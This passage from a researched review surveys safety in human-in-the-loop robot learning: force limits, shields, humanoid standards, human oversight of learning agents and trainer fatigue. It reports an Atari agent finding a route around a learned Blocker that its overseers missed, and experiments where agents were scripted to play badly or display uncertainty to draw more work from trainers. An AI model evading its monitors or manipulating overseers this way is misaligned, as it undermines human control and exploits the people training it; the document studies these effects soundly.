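Simulating 2 seconds ahead also took almost five times as long as the movement, which is too slow for a real robot. So Kiemel and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a collision. The robot dodges whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold, and an engineer can lower the threshold to make the robot more cautious. In one comparison with the simulated person, a more cautious setting increased the average time between collisions from 96 to 191 seconds but reduced the number of targets the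 robot reached from 0.79 to 0.49 per second.

A collision every two or three minutes is far too often for a robot near a trainer. The rate depends on the task, however, and in a basketball task the trained robot went more than 20,000 seconds without hitting the simulated person. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Munich results, because Kiemel and colleagues count any contact as a collision, even if the person touches a stationary arm. In their test with a real arm, the obstacles existed only in software, so nobody was in danger.

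### Limiting the force of contact

Robots that assemble things have to press on them, so keeping clear isn't an option. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, limit how hard a learning robot can push. Their controller allows a large force while the arm moves freely and reduces the limit as soon as a sensor in the wrist detects contact:

F_limit = F_max × [a + (1 − a)e^(−F/θ)]

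F is the measured contact force, and F_max is the limit in free space, which was 30 N in the experiments. The numbers a and θ determine how far and how quickly the limit falls. For example, if a is 0.15 and θ is 1.27 N, an arm pushing as hard as it can against a rigid surface starts with a limit of 30 N. Once the sensor measures 30 N, the limit drops to 4.5 N. The next values are 5.2, 4.9 and 5.0 N, and the force settles there. If the limit responded too strongly to small changes in force, it would swing up and down without settling.

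Stranghöner and colleagues tested the controller on a real arm commanded to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. In 20 trials, the force settled within 1 N of the 5 N target in about 0.3 seconds on average. People giving demonstrations by remote control succeeded every time with this limit, compared with 90% of the time with an existing method that applies the same restriction at all times. The robot then took three hours on the real equipment to learn to insert an industrial connector with less than half a millimetre of clearance.

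For a trainer's hand, 30 N is well below the sustained limit of 140 N in ISO/TS 15066. But the controller limits only the force of the motors, and the force of the first impact also depends on the arm's speed and mass. The sensor is in the wrist, so it doesn't detect an elbow pressing someone against a wall. The limit also applies separately in each direction, so a diagonal push could settle at almost 9 N. Stranghöner and colleagues designed the system to prevent damage during assembly and didn't test it on people. It would protect a trainer best if combined with a speed limit.

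### When the assumptions fail

A proof that a robot is safe applies only while its assumptions hold, and ordinary training can break them. When a trainer bends down to look at the gripper, the arm may block the camera's view of them. Someone lunging for a falling part may move a hand at 3 metres per second. In the time the Munich arm takes to stop, that hand would travel about 68 cm, more than the 45 cm the shield allows for, so the arm could still be moving when they collide. Correcting the arm by pushing it also requires the trainer to touch it.

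| Method | Trainer hidden from the sensors | Trainer faster than expected | Trainer has to touch the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich shield | May treat the space as empty | Arm may still be moving at contact | Arm stays still |
| Distance barriers and permitted directions | No limit near the hidden person | Robot may be unable to retreat in time | Robot keeps away |
| Backup movements | Software may not predict the collision | Software underestimates the risk | Robot dodges the trainer's hand |
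| Contact-force limit | Works if the sensor feels the contact | First impact may be harder | Contact is possible within the limit |

Designers can protect people the sensors can't see by treating any hidden space as occupied. The robot then stops more often, but it fails safely. Designers can also assume a higher speed for the person, which again slows the robot's work. Touch needs different protection, so a sensible arrangement would use separation monitoring while the arm moves fast, then switch to low speed and a force limit before the trainer's hand reaches it. The switch must not depend on the learned policy, or an update could disable it.

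### Why stopping can be dangerous for a humanoid

The Munich proof relies on an arm fixed to a table being stable when it stops. A walking humanoid that freezes mid-step can fall even with its power on. To stop safely, it first has to step, kneel or sit down, which takes time, space and working motors.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft, an early stage at which national members send comments. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid that a trainer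 steers by remote control throughout a demonstration. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use such robots.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September on a review of five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoid and legged robots. None of the five had been published. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers may have to show that their humanoids comply with it before those texts are available.

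China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. That limit helps with collisions but does little about falls. A 60 kg humanoid walking at that speed has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, but it releases roughly 400 joules if it collapses.

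On 15 September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot that it says can work safely near people without barriers. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people with new sensors and AI software, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

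Kneeling is a sensible response because it brings the robot's weight closer to the ground before a fall can happen, but it only helps if the robot detects the person early enough. If kneeling took 1.5 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 2.4 metres in that time. The Bloomberg report gives neither the kneeling time nor the detection distance, and it describes humanoids with legs as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, writes that a polished demonstration only shows what a robot does in ideal conditions. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how reliably Digit 5 will avoid a person standing next to it.

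## Using people to stop unsafe actions

A safety shield blocks only the dangers that its sensors can detect and its designers anticipated. A person can recognize many others at a glance, including some that nobody could describe in code. Many developers therefore have someone watch the system while it learns and step in before it does harm. The system also learns from these interventions.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

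*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) turned this arrangement into a formal training method. A person sees each action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even once, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. Software records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it, and a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions. Once the Blocker is accurate enough, it permanently replaces the person.

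Two of the researchers tested this on three Atari games, watching every frame for about four and a half hours while the games ran in slow motion. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose which events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. Neither agent caused a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

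An earlier Road Runner Blocker performed much worse. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, which the Blocker failed to recognize as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Mistakes people make while overseeing an agent can therefore cause harm long after they stop overseeing it.

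Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes instead of blocking them, but the agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was mainly because the network forgot what it had learned about the danger as it kept learning, so the blocking has to stay in place even after the agent seems safe.

The researchers estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

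C is the total time, t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted catastrophes so rarely that ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting enough examples would then take 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or almost a year of daily eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

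### Taking over a real robot

Much current work with real robots builds on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The operator first steers the robot through the task 20 to 30 times with a SpaceMouse, a small desktop control that moves the arm in three dimensions. The robot then practises by itself, and if it gets stuck or heads into trouble, the operator overrides it by moving the SpaceMouse. In SHaRe-RL, Stranghöner and colleagues' assembly system with the contact-force limit, the operator holds down a button for as long as they want control.

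HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Human corrections go into both, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice store. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so the robot learns from a correction more often than from one of its own actions.

The update first trains a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. The critic's estimate moves towards

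r + γQ(s′,a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's choice there, and γ is slightly below 1. The reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. If the next step is worth 0.9 and γ is 0.98, the current one is worth about 0.88. Success therefore raises the estimated value of the steps that led to it, including the operator's, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. The robot receives the updated policy during the session.

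Luo and colleagues report 100% success on every task, from plugging in a memory card to assembling a shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6. Operators intervened often at first and less as the robot improved.

HIL-SERL protects people less than the Atari method does, because its operator reacts to a robot that is already moving, whereas the Atari overseer approved each action before it happened. Luo and colleagues rely on the robot's low-level controller to make random exploration safe. In one task where the robot moved very fast, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, they didn't use live corrections because these would have been impractical.

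Taking control can also make the robot jerk if the operator's hand is in a different position from the robot's. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a system for robot hands that prevents this. When the operator presses a foot pedal to take over, the robot's hand starts from its current pose and copies only the glove's movements from then on. The system also uses the takeovers to train a model that predicts risk, much as the Atari Blocker learned from blocked actions. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), an operator who can't correct a dangerous state triggers an emergency reset, which ends the attempt and marks it as a failure.

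### Learning more from each correction

HIL-SERL stores what the operator did, but a takeover also shows that the operator rejected what the robot was about to do. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both actions as a pair, and training pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The pull is stronger when the critic scores the operator's action above the policy's current choice. If the scores are 0.8 for the operator's action and 0.3 for the policy's choice, the target strength is about 0.62. If the scores are reversed, it is about 0.38, so the operator has less influence once the policy seems to have found a better action.

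On a real robot arm, the trained policy pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. Mo and colleagues say operators intervened less than with earlier methods, but they show the intervention rates only as curves.

Operators usually steered the robot back towards the right path, but in one test they only moved it away from danger. Success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52%, and a rival method's success rate fell from 66% to 30%. An operator who only gets the arm away from someone's hand therefore teaches the robot less than one who also demonstrates the task. A method that tolerates crude corrections loses less performance when operators put safety first.

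When an operator rescues a robot that has drifted off course and the attempt succeeds, ordinary training gives the drifting some of the credit. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PACT, which uses a model of task progress to find the stretch where things went wrong and lowers the value of the actions in it. The reduction depends on how much higher a value the critic assigns to the policy's action than to the operator's. If those values are 0.6 and 0.4, PACT subtracts 0.2 at the end of the stretch but only about 0.01 at the start, where the actions may have been harmless.

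Across five tasks on a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The operator controlled 32.3% of the robot's steps instead of 47.1%, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. HIL-SERL's developers report a 100% success rate, far above the 58.0% found here, so success rates from papers with different tasks, robots and operators aren't comparable.

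### Why the operator is still exposed

An intervention rate counts only the time an operator spends steering. If each step takes equally long, PACT's results imply that steering time fell by more than 40%. But the session became only 22% shorter, and the operator has to pay attention throughout, because someone who looks away for a minute may miss a movement that needed stopping.

Operators may also have to work within the robot's reach. In HIL-SERL, some tasks reset automatically, but in others a person had to put things back, including a USB cable after each attempt. The researchers also periodically returned memory cards and shelf panels to their holders so that the robot would learn to cope with different grips. Supervision can therefore put the operator at greater risk even as it reduces the risk to the robot and its surroundings.

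### Working from outside the robot's reach

The most direct solution is to put the operator and the controls beyond the arm's reach. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) recommends this for automated laboratories, where remote control lets people respond to hazards without being exposed to them. Distance also protects an operator who reacts too late, but anyone who has to go back in to reset the task loses that protection. SHaRe-RL includes a scripted movement that returns the robot to its starting position, so training can continue without anyone reaching in.

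A remote operator may see less than someone beside the robot. *HiL-ResRL* gives the example of a plug that isn't fully inserted, which a person can see but the robot's base camera may miss. An operator relying on that camera would then miss it too.

Remote control can also be tiring. *GUIDER* (2026) reports that it often increases mental workload, because operators must turn every intention into detailed commands while tracking a distant scene. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Ten people who used a robot to drill rated their workload at 61.7 on average when they steered it remotely and 32.9 when it did part of the work itself. This suggests that continuous steering is demanding, but the study didn't compare remote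 operators with nearby ones, and the robot wasn't learning.

*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) compared people's workload when they worked near a robot and farther away, and found no significant difference. However, that robot moved predictably, and people may find it much harder to work beside one whose behaviour keeps changing.

### Practising in simulation first

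Training a robot in simulation can keep its worst mistakes from hurting anyone, as it did with the cup-carrying robot. But PACT's developers warn that policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the AI system. Simulation is therefore least reliable for the movements that matter most to a trainer, such as the robot's reaction when someone suddenly reaches in. Engineers also have to build the simulation, and any further training on the real robot exposes the trainer to danger again.

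### Asking about behaviour before trying it

In 2019, DeepMind and researchers at Berkeley proposed showing people imagined behaviour, so that they could point out dangers before the agent encountered them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call the method ReQueST. A neural network first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. Software then uses it to create four kinds of imagined behaviour:

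- behaviour whose reward the system is unsure about
- behaviour it expects to earn a high reward, which can expose mistakes in its idea of the task
- behaviour it expects to earn a low reward, such as a car leaving the road as fast as possible
- behaviour unlike anything it has shown before

A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the reward model.

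In a simple navigation task, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But software simulated the human user, and the network learned about the environment from random movements. A real robot arm moving randomly could hit someone before the questions began. Reddy and colleagues note that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace the random data.

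*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its dangers. Rating imagined behaviour took another 10 hours. The resulting agent had to collect three apples, in one version of the task without falling off the edge. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell at least 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. However, the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

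Rahtz and colleagues call the contractors' work "extremely monotonous", and some contractors reported mild motion sickness because the display lagged. The researchers recommend good pay, as many breaks as people need, and shorter sessions spread among more people. They left tests on real robots to future work. They also point out that some dangers come without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until the moment it lets go, so there may be no examples of nearly unsafe behavior to learn from.

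### Automating the corrections

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the gripper's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, and that point isn't behind the gripper, AutoSERL moves the gripper back towards the path. If the robot stalls near the object, AutoSERL returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The corrections stop once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten of them in an attempt.

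AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks, such as inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. It reached this level faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, equally fast on two and more slowly on one. Learning to hang up a spoon took 35 minutes instead of 70. These results are impressive for a method that needs only one demonstration, but the main tests always started from the same position. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the paper doesn't report how long that took.

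AutoSERL avoids obstacles because the demonstrated path avoids them. Its corrections don't depend on where people are, so a correction could move the arm towards a trainer who had leaned in after the demonstration. AutoSERL reduces the need for someone to be there, but it doesn't replace a shield that detects people.

*UniIntervene* uses a model trained partly on past human interventions to make most of the corrections. On five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But the model intervenes when the robot stops making progress, not when the robot endangers someone, so the operator still has to watch for danger and has fewer routine corrections to keep them involved.

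### What researchers measured

| Study | Results for the robot or agent | Results for people |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Catastrophes, game scores | Hours of oversight |
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Success, speed, training time | No workload or injury measure |
| Mo and colleagues (OHP-RL) | Success, speed | Intervention rate |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues (PACT) | Success, training time | Intervention rate |
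| Liu, Yu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | Success, training time | No workload or injury measure |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Unsafe events, apples collected | Hours worked, reports of motion sickness |
| *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* | Not a learning robot | Workload questionnaire |

The AutoSERL paper gives operator fatigue as a reason for automating corrections, but doesn't measure it. The intervention rate can't substitute for a measure of fatigue, because it can fall either when the robot improves or when a tired operator stops noticing its mistakes.

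## How training tires people and how agents draw more feedback from them

Trainers usually give less feedback as training goes on, as Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers did. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar decline among people who trained Tetris agents over the internet for up to a week. The cause could be a tired trainer or a better agent, as with falling intervention rates.

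### Less feedback for an agent that has improved

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues mention fatigue as one explanation for the decline and test another, that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Trainers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

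The dog actually followed a script. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk straight across the green squares, a second saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the last round, it took the roundabout route for everyone. The average rating for the first step of that round was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 from those who had seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those who had seen it take the best route.

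Fatigue can't explain this difference, because everyone trained for the same three short rounds. People marked the same step good or bad depending on whether it was an improvement. The experiment was too short to show how much fatigue adds in a long session.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is what it can expect from that state if it acts as it usually does. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent chooses correctly half the time, V is 5, so the right action gets a mark of Q − V = +5 and the wrong one −5. Once the agent is right 90% of the time, V is 9, and the marks become +1 and −9.

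A trainer who follows this formula gives less and less praise but objects more strongly to each mistake. A tired trainer would probably let mistakes pass as well. So when feedback becomes scarce, developers could check for fatigue by seeing whether the trainer still responds to errors.

Some algorithms work badly when praise fades, whatever the cause. TAMER, for example, treats weaker praise as a lower score. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward, because the single reward had lowered the predicted score for staying. A trainer too tired to praise a larger robot enough could make it drive towards them.

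The researchers' own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on whether the agent's behaviour is improving, so any praise makes an action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each. A newcomer might need much longer, but using an algorithm that needs less repetition is a good way to reduce fatigue.

### Changes in the quality of ratings

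The quality of feedback can also decline. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, by the feeling they expressed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot.

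Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the data also fit other explanations. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per label to under 9, but the biggest increase in speed came well before the biggest drop in agreement. The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The longest gaps came in the later batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines, so the study doesn't show whether fatigue, outside pressure or changing standards caused the drop.

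The task in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is closer to chatbot training. Raters compared pairs of AI-written answers, with five people using each of three rating formats. Over long sessions, rating quality declined less with a format that lets raters record hesitation than with a forced choice between two answers. The hesitation format was also 15.7% faster. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the design of a rating form affects how quickly people tire.

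Raters can also contradict themselves when they aren't tired. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A test for fatigue therefore has to show that a person is more inconsistent late in a session than from one day to another.

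Some of these answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference. A rater who has to choose between two equally dull answers may prefer neither, but the choice is still recorded as data.

Mistakes by many raters partly cancel out when they are random, but not when they lean in the same direction. If most raters start to favour the shorter answer after two hours because it is quicker to read, a reward model will learn that people like short answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check for such effects, which it presents as possible but not established.

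### Eight-hour days for robot operators

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). He works for Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells movement data to robot companies. He uses mechanical controllers to make the arms lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. Flores told the newspaper that the repetition "can cause some discomfort".

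Working days are similar at some Chinese sites. Digital Today's *China steps up humanoid robot job training to prepare deployment* quotes site officials saying that some instructors repeat the same movements for eight hours a day. An executive at a company on the same campus said that a robot hand needs more than 10,000 repetitions on average to learn one new skill. At one repetition every 20 seconds, 10,000 would take about seven eight-hour days. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the news site Rest of World, describes workers who spend their days in virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons, folding clothes or opening and closing a microwave door hundreds of times. Hou's *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (2026) describes a Beijing centre where nearly 200 people train 100 humanoids.

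Most of these operators produce demonstrations for later training. Because the robot copies their movements, the operators face monotony and strain more than the sudden movements an exploring robot makes.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, operators worked for an average of 62 minutes before reporting discomfort with an ordinary screen, 63 minutes with a 3D screen and 19 minutes with a virtual reality headset. The team tested each device in nine sessions but excluded four short ones as outliers, two with the 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes) and two with the headset (3 and 8 minutes). Including them lowers the averages to about 54 minutes for the 3D screen and 16 minutes for the headset. Either way, a typical operator who starts an eight-hour shift in a headset will feel uncomfortable within half an hour. The team recommends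 screens for long sessions at a fixed station.

Operators also get faster with practice. Over five to seven weeks, six operators using ordinary screens went from 180–400 successful items per working hour to 790–1,030, or one every 3.5 seconds at the fastest rate. The team rightly presents this as a benefit of training, but faster operators also repeat the same movement more often each hour.

If operators move inefficiently, the robot may learn to do the same. When the team trained policies on demonstrations with unnecessary detours, the policies kept about 90% of the extra distance. The team was mainly concerned with detours caused by poor equipment, such as delayed video, but a policy would presumably copy a tired operator's detours too. *FieldGen* (2025) mentions that tired operators unconsciously fall into stereotyped movements, but it gives this as a reason for its method and doesn't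 measure it.

Normal data cleaning can hide fatigue. When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the attempt, because his company doesn't want robots to learn from mistakes. But if an operator spills more often in the seventh hour than in the first, the deleted attempts are the best evidence of it. A company could log when each deleted attempt happened without using the attempt for training.

### Robots that keep asking questions

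A robot can learn from fewer examples if it asks about the cases it finds hardest. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. Simon asked a question at every turn in one version, only under certain conditions in another, and only when the teacher invited a question in a third. People preferred all three to a version that never asked, and the robot learned better with questions. But being asked a question at every turn annoyed people and made the interaction feel one-sided.

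Twenty questions that the teacher invites may be less tiring than ten that interrupt, so counting questions can underestimate how much they tire the teacher. This is one reason to limit how often a robot may ask questions, just as employers limit working hours.

### An agent that played worse when its trainer went quiet

An agent can also get more feedback by changing how it behaves. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a TAMER agent could keep its trainer's attention by playing Tetris badly.

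The researchers first tested whether trainers give less feedback once the agent seems good enough, in which case deceiving them might produce more. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and trained similarly good agents, so deceiving trainers brought no benefit.

The researchers first asked students to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move. For the main experiment, they asked students to do so if they felt it was necessary. Students using the ordinary agent then gave less feedback than before, so a small change of wording can apparently affect how much people work.

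The agent tracked its trainer's attention with two running totals, which it updated after every piece:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The feedback rate was a/b. If a trainer responds to every piece, a and b both settle at 1.25 and the rate is 1. After one missed piece, a drops to 0.25 and the rate to 0.2. After a second, the rate is 0.04, but a single response brings it back to about 0.8. The agent chose at random among five placements: the one with the highest predicted score, the second-best, one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. A lower feedback rate made the bad placements more likely. Play could therefore get worse as soon as the trainer ignored a piece or two, and improve again after one response.

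Nineteen students trained an ordinary TAMER agent, and 30 trained the reactive agent. Another 30 trained an agent that used the feedback rate of someone in the reactive group, so its play got worse for reasons unrelated to its own trainer. This third group let the researchers separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of an agent playing badly in response to its trainer's silence.

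The amount of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than either of the other two groups, including the reactive agents (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes for the tests, so the mistakes didn't lower the other agents' results.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than 10 lines per game, because they reasoned that deliberate mistakes stand out only if the agent otherwise plays well. Among these trainers, the 10 in the reactive group gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 with ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

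This would be weak evidence even with more trainers. The selection kept 16 of 19 trainers in one group but only 10 of 30 in the other, partly because it also excluded people whose match in the third group had failed. The two groups were no longer a random split. People who trained a good agent despite its deliberate mistakes may have been unusually persistent, and might have pressed more keys with any agent.

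Later descriptions overstate these results. The paper's introduction states that having an agent play badly when its trainer is silent increases feedback, and its discussion claims to have established the first causal connection between misbehaviour and teacher attention. Li and colleagues, including Knox, repeat that the agent can induce people to give more feedback, but don't mention that the effect was marginal and appeared only among successful trainers. The finding that deliberate mistakes made the agents learn less is better supported.

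Knox and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. Feedback on bad placements may help an agent distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, but the agent needs to choose among the best few. Or the mistakes may have frustrated the trainers, whose feedback then got worse. The researchers proposed re-scoring the same placements with a fixed rule to see which explanation was right. If frustration was the cause, the agent's mistakes harmed both the trainer's experience and the agent's training.

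### A display that drew nearly four times as much feedback

Li and colleagues added a bar chart above the Tetris board without changing how the agent played. For 16 of their 51 trainers, the chart showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For 19 others, it showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement. The remaining 16 saw no chart.

The uncertainty measure depended on how similar the current situation was to those in which the trainer had already given feedback:

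U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

The three values of d are the distances to the three most similar situations. In an invented example, these distances are 10, 20 and 40, so U is 17.5. If the trainer presses a key, the current situation joins the list at distance 0. The three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U drops to 6. It drops by the same amount whether the trainer presses the good or the bad key, and whether or not the judgement is correct.

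| Chart | Trainers | Feedback | Training time | Average lines cleared by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Agent's performance | 16 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 1,242 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 645 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in the agents' final play weren't (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). The experiment shows that people can do far more work without any sign of a better result, but not that the uncertainty chart made agents worse. Trainers with the uncertainty chart also gave about three times as much feedback per hour as those with no chart.

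Much of this extra work came too late to help. The agents made their progress within roughly the first 600 pieces, but trainers with the uncertainty chart were still giving feedback after 6,000. These trainers also responded to a wider range of board shapes than trainers with the performance chart.

Li and colleagues suspected that people were pressing keys just to make the bar go down. To test this, they took the records of trainers who had seen no chart and added random good or bad marks to some of the placements those trainers had left unmarked. When they marked 25% of these placements, the simulated agents ended up with about the same average uncertainty and final performance as the real ones. The 25% rate matched less well later in training, when 50% fitted the uncertainty levels better. This supports their explanation, but other kinds of careless feedback might produce similar numbers.

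The team also gave trainers a personality questionnaire, which 38 completed. Among those who saw the performance chart, people with higher empathy scores gave more feedback (a correlation of 0.60). Among those who saw the uncertainty chart, people with higher empathy scores trained worse agents (−0.73). Empathy had no clear relationship with the amount of feedback in this second group, so the results don't show that empathetic people pressed keys to reassure an uncertain agent. Li and colleagues calculated 24 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. A larger study is needed to find out whether empathetic trainers are easier to overwork.

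In both experiments, researchers designed the behaviour meant to draw feedback. The agents didn't learn for themselves that playing badly or showing uncertainty could keep a trainer giving feedback. A TAMER agent couldn't have learned this, because it gives no weight to future feedback.

Companies could still make the same mistake by design if they judged an interface by how much feedback it collected. They would choose the uncertainty chart, although trainers who used it did nearly four times the work for agents that cleared about 30% fewer lines. Knox and colleagues recommend considering whether more feedback is worth the human effort, and suggest that an agent might call on its trainer only when it lacks confidence. This would require a better measure of confidence than the one Li and colleagues used, which showed high uncertainty for any unfamiliar board, even if the trainer had no opinion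 about the move.

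## What robots and chatbots can get people to do

The bar chart in Li and colleagues' Tetris experiment led trainers to do extra work without being asked. A robot or chatbot that talks can ask outright, plead, object to an order or argue its case. Researchers have tested all of these on people, mostly using robots with lines written in advance. These experiments measure how people respond, but they don't show whether a system would ever learn to behave this way.

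### Robots that urge people to keep working

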